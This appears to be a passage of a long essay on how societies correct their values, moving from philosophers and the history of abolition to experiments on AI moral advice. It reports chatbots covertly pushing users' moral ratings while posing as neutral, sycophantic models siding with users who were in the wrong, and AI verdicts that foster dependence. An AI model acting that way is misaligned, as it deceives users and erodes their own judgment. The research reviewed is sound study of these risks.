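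Societies can correct a value even when its victims can't object to it. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it abolished slavery, although it is hard to know what changes the cattle would have wanted.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also thinks that moral insight is collective, but he puts more trust in conversation. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that he sees morality as a "social technology" for widening people's limited sympathy. In his view, societies make progress by overcoming the problems they have, and there are no moral truths waiting for people to discover. He thinks the abolition of slavery and the expansion of opportunities for women were needlessly slow because people had no good method for dealing with complaints.

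Kitcher distinguishes two obstacles to change through complaint. In exclusion, the victims complain and nobody listens. In false consciousness, they don't complain because they have absorbed their society's judgments. His remedy for exclusion is an "ideal conversation", in which everyone affected has a representative, and the participants use the best available information and respond to each other with sympathy. This doesn't help people who have no complaint, so Kitcher adds that societies should periodically review the ideals they hold out to different groups, even when nobody has objected. Frederic Kellogg lists this among eleven principles of Kitcher's method in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022).

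Country B has both problems. The daughter is excluded because the officials treat her letter as a request for special favours. The old man who has stopped wanting visitors may be a case of false consciousness. Reopening the appeals panel wouldn't help him because he would never appeal, so someone would have to visit him without being asked.

One of Kitcher's commentators objects that moral progress has come mostly from oppressed people seizing some of the power that others used against them, and very little from conversation. The American suffragists had to fight for decades before most men would take them seriously. Kitcher can reply that he is describing how people ought to settle such questions, and that men's refusal to converse was one of the mistakes his method would correct. That is fair, but a method that works only once the powerful agree to use it needs something else to get it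 started. Kellogg thinks that conflict itself can change people's habits and the terms of a debate. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who went to prison in 1999 for helping patients to die. After that, the argument moved beyond whether such a death was suicide or murder.

Anderson and Kitcher would both protect the channels people use to complain. Anderson would also protect the power to strike, boycott and leave, because a society can regularly hear its critics without ever changing anything.

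### Feelings that spread between people

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that reasoning usually comes after a moral judgment. On his account, a person who hears about an act immediately feels that it is right or wrong, then looks for reasons, mostly to convince other people. Her reasons can influence them, chiefly by giving them new feelings, but they can also be influenced just by knowing that she and her friends disapprove. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason against their first feeling or change it by private reflection, but he thought both were rare.

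He often illustrates this with a story about Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother who sleep together once. They use contraception, enjoy the experience and tell nobody. Most people say this is wrong. When an interviewer reminds them that no child could result and nobody was hurt, many run out of reasons but don't change their minds.

Later experiments make this look less decisive. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so they may have had a reason for their judgment. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton and colleagues gave people either a weak or a strong argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument made people more accepting if they had to think for two minutes before answering. So reasons can change a moral judgment, at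 least briefly and in a laboratory, but people may need time to think first.

If Haidt is broadly right, people correct a value when someone they like or trust feels differently about it. Attitudes to gay people in the United States changed unusually fast, and Anderson thinks it was tremendously important that so many came out to relatives and colleagues who already loved or trusted them. In 1986 Justice Lewis Powell cast a deciding Supreme Court vote to uphold a ban on gay sex. He told one of his clerks that he had never known a gay person. The clerk was gay but didn't correct him. British abolitionists could not introduce most voters to an enslaved person, but they printed a diagram of a slave ship with captives packed in rows below deck, and people hung it on their walls.

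This process doesn't favour good values, because contempt can also spread between friends. Haidt's remedy, in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), is to bring together people who disagree but feel enough of a common bond to listen to each other. Such a group can reason well because individuals are bad at finding evidence against what they already feel, but good at finding flaws in what others say.

B therefore has a reason to regret losing its assessors, even if the AI adviser is more accurate. The assessors sat in people's kitchens, then went home and talked about what they had seen. A score of 3 for social contact contains some of the same information, but hardly anyone will be upset enough by it to talk about it at home.

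### Selection among cultures

Hanson looks for correction on a much larger scale, in cultural evolution. He calls it humanity's superpower in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with the blogger Ivan. People copy behaviour from many others, and the behaviours that help them thrive spread, much as useful genes do. He fears that this process has stopped working for values.

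Hanson's argument starts from the difference between habits one person can vary and habits a whole culture has to share. A fisherman can try a new net, and if he catches more fish, his neighbours will copy him. But he can't try a new form of marriage or a new property rule on his own, because these work only if everyone around him accepts them. Hanson's example of a rule with a very wide scope is the ban on selling organs. Only Iran lets people sell a kidney, so people elsewhere can't test a kidney market by starting one.

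A shared norm faces a real test only when whole cultures that hold it do better or worse than others. Hanson compares this to biology, where some features are common to an entire species and can improve only if some species flourish and others die out. He also compares it to business, where employees can experiment with much of their work, but a company's basic culture applies to everyone, so bad company cultures disappear mostly when companies fail. He says that industries with many small firms innovate more overall than those with a few big ones.

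Whether selection can keep cultures healthy depends on how many cultures there are, how much better the good ones do, how fast the environment changes, and how much cultures change for reasons unrelated to success. Hanson compares this to driving on a winding road. A driver can follow the road if she goes slowly and can see the bends, but above some speed she will leave it however much she wants to stay on it.

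Hanson says conditions in 1700 were good for correcting societies' values. The world contained hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people living close to starvation. If one adopted a harmful marriage custom, its neighbours would soon absorb what was left of it. The economy had been doubling only about once in a thousand years, and villagers tried to do everything as their parents had.

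Since then, all four conditions have become worse. Governments turned peasants into Frenchmen or Germans, often by force, which left a hundred or two hundred national cultures. In the last century the world's elites have come to resemble one another so closely that Hanson speaks of a single monoculture. Because of wealth and peace, he says, "cultures hardly ever die anymore". The economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Values now change much faster, mostly because activists campaign to change them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay Ivan wrote after the interview, quotes Hanson's complaint that our greatest heroes are people who pushed for big changes that had little to do with whether a culture would survive.

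The more cultures there are, the more likely it is that at least one will find a norm that copes with a new condition, which others can then copy. If each culture independently has a 1% chance of finding such a norm, the chance that at least one does is 1% with one culture and about 63% with 100. With 100,000 cultures, it is practically certain.

Hanson concludes that cultures are drifting. Most of their new values have never passed a test, and most untested changes to something that works will make it worse. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of this drift. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, replace the present civilisation over several centuries.

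Hanson's forecast is the weakest part of his case, but his argument about values doesn't depend on it. The forecast relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, and the economist Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". AI may also do much of the innovating. Hanson accepts that machines could replace the missing people, but he doubted that cheap enough ones would arrive in time, and that doubt looks much weaker now.

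A deeper objection is that a culture can be well adapted without being good. Slavery was common for thousands of years among societies that flourished and conquered their neighbours. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish do come to dominate, selection will have worked as it should, so it is unclear what Hanson is worried about. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that its successors would discard. He wrote that Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. This worry is sensible, but it relies on judging the future by the values people have now. On this view, a culture must survive to keep its good values, but its survival can't show which values those are.

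But one part of the argument doesn't depend on treating survival as the test. When every country adopts a new value at the same time, nobody can see how people would have fared without it. B would then have no neighbour to compare itself with, whether it cared about birth rates or loneliness.

So Hanson's account gives people who disagree with him a reason to protect differences between societies. It also conflicts with Anderson's. Ivan notes that small communities with unusual values tend to lose their children to the majority unless they are very insular. A world of ten thousand closed sects would have plenty of variety, but each might keep its members from hearing critics or leaving. Anderson would object that the powerful in such sects never have to answer to anyone.

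### Britain and the American South

Abolition is a test case for all of these ideas. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, the view that the Atlantic slave trade should end went from eccentric to popular in both Britain and the United States in the 1780s, and both countries passed laws against the trade in 1807. Britain later abolished slavery, while the American South came to defend it more firmly.

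In Britain, opponents of slavery could use almost every means of persuasion. A chronology by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, dates their committee to 1787 and the first parliamentary move towards gradual abolition to 1792. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes large numbers of pamphlets, poems and sermons, petitions from all over the country, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, published a bestselling autobiography. Newton and other former slave traders testified before official inquiries. Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, after what Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* calls the greatest mass petitioning campaign in British history, but the slaves were not free until 1838.

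The abolition campaign did worst when British politics was least open. HistPhil reports that a conservative backlash to the French Revolution halted the campaign's momentum for a time. In those years the government restricted public meetings and prosecuted radicals, and politicians could dismiss abolitionists as friends of the French.

White Southerners also used to argue about slavery in public. In January 1832, a few months after Nat Turner led a bloody slave revolt, Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation but decided against acting. Many slaveholders still called slavery a necessary evil. Later that year Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published a long defence of slavery.

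In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed more than 100,000 newspapers and tracts to clergymen, officials and other prominent people in the South. In Charleston a mob took the mail from the post office and burned it. The Postmaster General let Southern postmasters hold back such material. Congress refused to ban the material and in 1836 made it an offence for postmasters to detain mail, but postmasters continued to do so. From May 1836 until December 1844, under what was called the gag rule, the House of Representatives set aside every petition about slavery without discussing it.

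In February 1837, Calhoun urged the Senate to refuse the antislavery petitions it had received, and in the same speech he called slavery "a positive good". He argued that abolitionist opinions would spread through Northern pulpits and schools if nobody stopped them. Calhoun, at least, combined valuing slavery with trying to keep criticism away from it.

Angelina Grimké, the daughter of a Charleston slaveholder, had already moved north when she wrote an antislavery appeal to the Christian women of the South in 1836. Charleston's postmaster destroyed copies of the pamphlet, and the authorities warned that they would arrest her if she came home. This would have made it hard for Southern women who shared her doubts about slavery to learn about her.

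This looks very much like a self-sealing change, but we can't conclude from the dates that the new value caused the suppression. Georgia and other states had passed laws against antislavery writings by 1830, before Dew or Calhoun made their arguments. Slaveholders feared revolts and were getting rich from cotton, and either would have given them a reason both to praise slavery and to silence its critics. The praise wasn't entirely new, either. The historian Larry Tise showed in *Proslavery* (1987) that Americans, many of them Northerners, had defended slavery since the early eighteenth century. The defence and the suppression probably strengthened each other, whichever came first.

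The comparison between Britain and the American South also doesn't show that free speech was the reason Britain gave up slavery and the South didn't. Slaveholders dominated the South's politics, and slavery supported much of its economy. In Britain, slaveholders were a rich minority and the slaves lived an ocean away, so voters could give up slavery without giving up their own servants or fields. White planters in Jamaica behaved much like Southerners when they had the chance. After a large slave revolt in 1831, they blamed missionaries, and mobs destroyed chapels. The planters lost because the decision was made in London, where they couldn't suppress abolitionist writing.

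Historians disagree about how far economic interest explains abolition. Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when the West Indian colonies had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it, so abolition went against Britain's economic interest. Even if Drescher is right, economic change may have helped abolition, because manufacturing was creating a new middle class that had little money in slavery and was used to organising. Parliament also paid the slaveholders 20 million pounds in compensation and paid the slaves nothing, which suggests that moral argument had not fully prevailed.

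Chance and war also mattered. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the start of the British abolition campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution. According to a summary of his view by the 80,000 Hours podcast, which interviewed him, people in many civilisations had questioned slavery, but a lasting campaign to abolish it succeeded only once. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent attempts. Their absence is good evidence that earlier societies could easily have kept slavery. It is weaker evidence about the nineteenth century, because nobody could start an independent campaign once the British one had succeeded.

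If Brown is right, open debate is far from enough to correct a society's values. Classical Athens had more open debate than most places but still practiced slavery. Britain had a fairly free press for most of the eighteenth century before the abolition campaign began.

Silencing critics works badly when censors can't reach all of them, and the gag rule partly defeated its own purpose for this reason. Northerners who cared little about slavery were angry that Congress ignored their petitions, and John Quincy Adams, a former president who sat in the House, attacked the rule for eight years until he got it repealed.

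But winning over the North didn't persuade the South. Slavery ended there in 1865, only 27 years after it ended in the British colonies, because the South lost a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Of the four accounts, Hanson's comes closest to this case, since one society defeated another with different values. But the North won largely because it had more people and factories, which would have helped it just as much if it had been fighting for slavery. Defeat also changed the South's laws much more than its values. Within about forty years, white Southerners had taken the vote from most black citizens, who thereby lost their best means of objecting to later changes.

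## Does AI advice change what people value, and do they come to depend on it?

John Newton, the former slave-ship captain, condemned the slave trade only after other people began asking about it. Many people now ask chatbots moral questions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

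Three claims about AI advice could each be true without the others: that it changes people's values, that people don't notice the change, and that they become less able to judge it. A woman might think less of her brother after talking to a chatbot, not realise the chatbot had influenced her, and still change her mind when he phones. The change would protect itself from correction only if it weakened her judgment.

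### Judgments that moved

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and another was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to move the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

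The chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for severity if they had rated it below 5. Twenty-six people received both kinds of argument and came back two weeks later. Their average rating of the acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. For the acts they had judged harshly, it fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Their average rating of the acts the chatbot left alone stayed at 5.4.

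These results are harder to interpret because the chatbot pushed everyone towards the middle, and someone who gives an extreme rating once will often give a milder one the next time just by chance. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the high and low ratings of acts that the chatbot had not discussed. Chance did not explain the shifts over five minutes. The two-week result is less clear, because high ratings of the undiscussed acts had also fallen by then, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Some of the gap that the push for leniency had opened between the two sets of ratings may therefore have closed. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

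In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly people lean in general towards moral rules, such as never killing an innocent person, and how strongly they lean towards good outcomes, such as saving as many people as possible. A single dilemma can't separate these leanings, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five might care a lot about the rule or might not care much about the five.

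They therefore used 20 dilemmas. In ten, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten, the harm would do too little good to be worth it, so both count against it. The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U, and that when they don't, a rule against harm decides it with probability D. The person then rejects the harm with probability U + (1 − U)D when rules and outcomes agree, and (1 − U)D when they conflict. U is the difference between these two rejection rates, and D is the rejection rate in conflicts divided by 1 − U. For example, someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases of agreement and six of the ten conflicts has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

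Lyu and colleagues built two versions of the model GPT-4o, one that argued from rules and one that argued from outcomes. In their first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one version, answering each after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. Each version had strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged.

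People saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they gave after talking to the chatbot. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, reduces this worry because it also asked about 11 public policies that the chatbots had not been built to discuss, including abortion, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The rule-based version made people lean more towards rules, and people who leaned more towards rules were less willing to support new policies. Through this shift towards rules, it lowered people's intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. The outcome-based version had no such effect on any policy. One explanation is that people who worry about breaking a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are, while people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will do.

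These policy results are indirect effects. They combine the chatbot's influence on people's leanings, which the experiment established, with a link between leanings and policy views that may have other causes. On their own, they don't show that people who talked to the rule-based version opposed more policies than people who talked to no chatbot.

People seem to follow an AI's opinion much more readily when it comes with reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people heard a whole group give a wrong answer before giving their own. Its 165 participants considered 18 moral dilemmas. In 12 of these, most participants first heard an answer that went against common moral opinion, while a control group heard nothing. Some heard the answer from six actors on a video call. Others heard it from what they thought was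 an AI, but was in fact an operator playing recordings in a robotic voice. The supposed AI gave its answer either alone or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

Participants moved 0.80 standard deviations further towards the AI's reasoned answers than towards its bare ones, and about as far towards the reasoned answers as towards the actors. In interviews, several people who had heard only bare answers dismissed the AI as undertrained. The comparison with the actors is between one AI that gave reasons and six people who gave none. Venerina and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted.

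### From verdicts to values

A rating of one manager's behaviour is a single judgment, not a lasting standard. The title of the Hong Kong study refers to moral values, but participants rated the same eight acts each time, so nobody knows whether they would have judged a new case differently. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each wrongdoer deserved to be punished, and the push for leniency did not significantly change the answers. Someone who gives the manager's favouritism a lower score but wants the same punishment may have started using the scale differently, without caring less about fairness.

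Lyu and colleagues come closer to measuring values, because a leaning towards rules affects a person's answers to many questions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested values even more directly by asking people what matters to them, using a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed set of considerations written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or arguing for any value.

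All three chatbots nevertheless moved people's priorities towards their own interests and away from their relations with others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations relative to the people who only read. It came mainly from what Schwartz calls self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

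Rahman and colleagues describe this as a change in which values are active while a person makes a judgment. It didn't last, so it isn't a value change, but it can still matter. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city when her partner wants to stay. If the conversation makes her career seem more important for an hour, and she accepts the job in that time, she may have to live with the decision for years.

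People's moral judgments stayed changed for two weeks in the experiments where a chatbot argued for a position, while their value priorities soon recovered in those where the chatbots were meant to be neutral. These experiments can't show how long people's values would stay changed if a chatbot argued for particular values. It might be weeks, since Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values that still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

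### What people noticed

Teng and colleagues conclude that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, but they did not report asking them about it. They asked how likeable and how convincing each chatbot was, and participants rated the persuasive one about the same as the one that talked about cats and dogs. This is weak evidence of unawareness, because a participant could notice that the chatbot kept arguing for leniency and like it just as much. The ratings do suggest that how convincing people find a chatbot is a poor predictor of how much it will influence them. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that people's opinions of the chatbots did not predict how much their priorities shifted.

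Participants in the conformity experiment gave each answer aloud and also wrote one down privately. When they had listened to the actors, 56% of their spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with fewer than 3% when they had listened to the AI that gave reasons. Many people who agreed with the actors were therefore just going along with them, while those who agreed with the AI seem to have believed what they said.

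Some of them also knew that the AI had influenced them. One participant told Venerina and colleagues that there had been something of a hint, but that the decision had still felt like his or her own. This participant noticed the influence and saw nothing wrong with it, much as someone might say that a friend had helped them see a problem clearly.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In the experiments so far, the chatbots either argued for a position or tried to stay neutral. Commercial chatbots often agree with the user instead, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

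An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

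The differences were larger when people read a single AI reply and imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. In these two experiments, the flattering reply raised people's sense of being in the right by 62% in one and 43% in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%.

The main weakness of the live experiment is that it had no neutral comparison, so the flattering chatbot may have made people more confident, or the critical one may have made them doubt themselves. A group that talked to no AI, like the one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), would help to separate these explanations. Also, nobody knew who had been at fault in the recalled conflicts, so some people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

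Flattery might work by drawing the user's attention away from the other person in a conflict. In its replies, the flattering chatbot mentioned that person less often and was less likely to bring up their point of view. A man who asks about a quarrel with his sister may spend eight rounds hearing about his own feelings. Nguyen describes a similar narrowing of attention, but here the user's own side of the story causes it.

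Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted the flattering chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The paper's title calls this dependence, which is too strong, because people can plan to use something again without depending on it. They would be dependent only if they found it hard to manage without the chatbot, or stopped checking whether it deserved their trust.

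People don't seem to check AI advice very well. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or free from bias about as often as the critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human didn't reduce its influence. Warning them about flattery may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a chatbot defended the user's behaviour for eight replies. Labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it affected them, so people can notice flattery and still be influenced by it.

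People don't always prefer an adviser that agrees with them, though. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then showed each person three AI advisers. One dilemma they describe is whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a parent who puts family first, one adviser recommends turning down the promotion because being there for the children matters. Another also recommends turning it down, but because that leaves her free for a bigger job later. The third recommends taking it because the money will help her care for the children.

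In 40% of choices, people picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that agreed with them on both values and decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The preference is mild, since choosing at random would give each adviser about 33%. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favour, so the "opposite" decision may sometimes have been the one the person wanted.

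This may be consistent with the popularity of flattery. In the sycophancy experiments, the chatbot judged something the user had already done or imagined having done, while Park's participants were thinking about what to do next. People probably welcome objections to a plan more readily than objections to something they have already done.

Park and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to hand over control. When people could decline all three advisers, they did so in 12% of their choices. This rose to 27% when the adviser would draft a message for them to review and to 38% when it would act on their behalf. People who ranked one value far above its rival were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. These choices were all hypothetical, however, and people may be less careful when they are tired and a chatbot has already written the message.

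### Asking an AI for the verdict

Sharma and colleagues studied AI use outside experiments by using AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgments, and the understanding of their own values, to the AI, whose values could then override theirs. A moderate case might be a user who regularly asks whether she is a good person, and a severe case might be one who writes that he trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

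Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, as the paper assumes for illustration, that is at least 10,000 severe cases a day. The researchers also looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

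In a typical case, a user asks whether her partner is manipulative, or whether she was wrong to be angry. The AI calls the partner toxic or narcissistic and tells the user to leave, without asking what she wants from a relationship. Users nearly always asked for such verdicts and rarely argued with them. This could be a sign of dependence, or the verdicts could match what the users already thought.

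Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for distortion. When they looked for cases of users actually making value judgments that were not authentically their own, they found none in the main sample. They do not treat this as reassuring, because their method relied on signs within the same conversation, such as a user expressing regret. The standpoint problem makes this limit worse, because a user whose values had changed would judge the conversation by her new values and might have nothing to regret. The method is therefore least likely to detect the most complete changes.

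To track changes over time, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe risk of some kind of distortion rose, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't be the whole explanation. The data can't separate three other possible causes. New Claude models came out around the time of the increase. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. And as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations just to complain about them, which would leave a larger share of troubling conversations among those rated.

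Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion than to conversations in general. But they rated conversations much worse than average when there were signs that they had actually made a judgment or taken an action that was not true to their values, partly because those signs often included regret. Users may therefore like being told what to think until they see the results, and they probably give most ratings before then.

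This matters because many companies train AI by using people's ratings to decide which answers to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, its scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such answers. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it does little to train the AI to ask users what they think before giving a verdict.

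The paper also describes users who clearly depend on an AI. Some consulted it before almost everything they did, and one pattern included questions such as whether to shower or eat first. But a single conversation can't show whether the AI made the person dependent or the person was already in trouble when they turned to it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no working support from other people. For someone in that position, a chatbot may be the best help available at the time, even if it would be a poor substitute for family or a doctor.

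Dependence is especially hard to study when it concerns values. Researchers can count the errors someone misses when she relies on an AI to add up invoices, but they have no such count when she relies on it to decide whether to forgive her father. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that most research on reliance covers tasks whose answers people can check. It adds that people who defer to AI on personal questions may feel less ownership of their judgments, but that these effects remain unclear.

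### Could people still judge afterwards?

The studies differ in which of the three claims they support:

| Study | Did judgments or values move? | Did people fail to notice? | Did people become less able to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Yes, ratings of particular acts | Only indirect evidence | Not tested |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes, leanings towards rules or outcomes | Not tested | Not tested |
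| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, value priorities, but only briefly | Only indirect evidence | Not tested |
| Venerina and colleagues | Yes, answers to dilemmas | Some noticed and didn't mind | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, views of one's own behaviour | Many called flattery objective | Not tested |
| Sharma and colleagues | No confirmed case in the main sample | Not measurable from the chats | Not tested |
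| Park and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The sycophancy experiments come closest to showing a loss of judgment. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were less inclined to think they should change, and willingness to reconsider is part of judgment. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy can "undermine users' capacity for self-correction". But the experiments measured how people felt about one conflict, immediately after one conversation. Someone who is sure she was right can still see her mistake the next day, when a friend describes how the conflict looked to the other person. She would have lost the capacity for self-correction only if the friend's description no longer made any difference to her.

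Researchers could test directly whether a change in values weakens people's ability to judge that change. They could have people who had become more lenient about the teacher with the ruler talk to someone who argued for the child, and see whether their ratings went back up. If they did, the change would still be open to challenge. Researchers could also give these people an unfamiliar case, ask them to find what was wrong with it, and compare their answers with those of people who had only talked about cats and dogs.

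The Hong Kong results give some reason to expect that such changes are reversible, since the same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others within an hour. Still, someone who changes her views in whichever direction a chatbot argues may not be judging very well. If so, five minutes with a chatbot revealed a weakness she already had.

A real loss of judgment would probably take longer to develop than any of these experiments lasted. The doctor stopped hearing fear in her patients' voices only after ten years of short conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel might also get out of practice at working out what the other person felt, but a study would have to follow her for months or years to find out.

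### When being moved is a fault

Being moved by an argument isn't a fault in itself. Mill relied on discussion to correct mistakes, which it couldn't do if it never changed anyone's mind. A participant who gave the teacher with the ruler a 3, talked about the child for five minutes and then gave the teacher a 5 may have learned something. If so, it isn't worrying that she kept the new rating for two weeks.

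This reading is plausible because the hidden instructions that Teng and colleagues gave their chatbot listed points that a good ethics teacher would raise. Their stated primary goal was to make the person's rating "more justified and more reflective". If the person had judged an act mildly, the chatbot was to bring up foreseeable harm, duties and overlooked alternatives. If the person had judged it harshly, the chatbot was to bring up pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information and whether the harm could be undone.

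But a good teacher would raise them with everyone. This chatbot chose its side from the participant's numerical answer, before she had explained anything, and would have argued the opposite if she had answered 7 instead of 3. Its instructions also told it to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. A barrister argues for one side too, but the jury knows this and hears from another barrister. The participant heard only one side and had reason to think she had heard the whole case.

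Colburn's test for covert influence is whether a view survives once the person learns what caused it. To find out how much the secrecy mattered, the researchers could have told participants what the chatbot had been doing and then asked for one more rating. If someone still gave the teacher a 5 because she now thought about the child's humiliation, her reason would have survived the disclosure. If her rating dropped back to 3, she had probably been following advice she took to be impartial.

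The conformity experiment is encouraging in one respect, because people largely ignored an AI that gave no reasons. But reasons only a sentence or two long could sway them, even though the researchers had attached those reasons to answers chosen for going against common opinion. A remark about minimising harm or the principle of double effect sounds like moral reasoning whether or not it fits the case. Venerina and colleagues did not compare good reasons with bad ones, as the researchers who tested arguments about Julie and Mark did, so this experiment can't show whether people were weighing the AI's reasons or just noticing that it gave some.

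A shift between putting rules first and putting outcomes first is even harder to call a fault. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about which should take priority, and someone who switches after 20 conversations has not obviously become worse at ethics. Lyu and colleagues worry instead about who decides which principles a widely used AI will argue from. That concern would remain even if every argument were good, because a popular chatbot can reach millions of people, while a persuasive teacher reaches a few hundred students.

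Flattery is the clearest case of a fault, and we can recognize it as one without knowing who was right in any conflict. A user who asks whether she behaved badly wants information, and an answer gives her that only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong, and she asks an AI that sides with 51% of people who are in the wrong, as the 11 models did on average with the Reddit posts. If it also sides with 90% of people who are in the right, a figure made up for this example, its support should raise her confidence that she was right from 50% to about 64%. If that figure were lower, its support should raise her confidence less. But if the AI has instructions to side with her whatever she did, its support should not raise her confidence at all.

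## Does handing thinking to AI weaken the reasoning needed to judge values?

None of the experiments on AI advice tested whether people had become worse at judging. Researchers have run such tests on other mental work by letting people use AI for a task, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading", and much of it is harmless, as when a shopper writes a list instead of memorising it. The worry is that someone who hands over enough of her thinking will also lose the reasoning she needs to judge whether her values are good.

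### Fractions without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Wrong answers had no penalty and the pay was fixed, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

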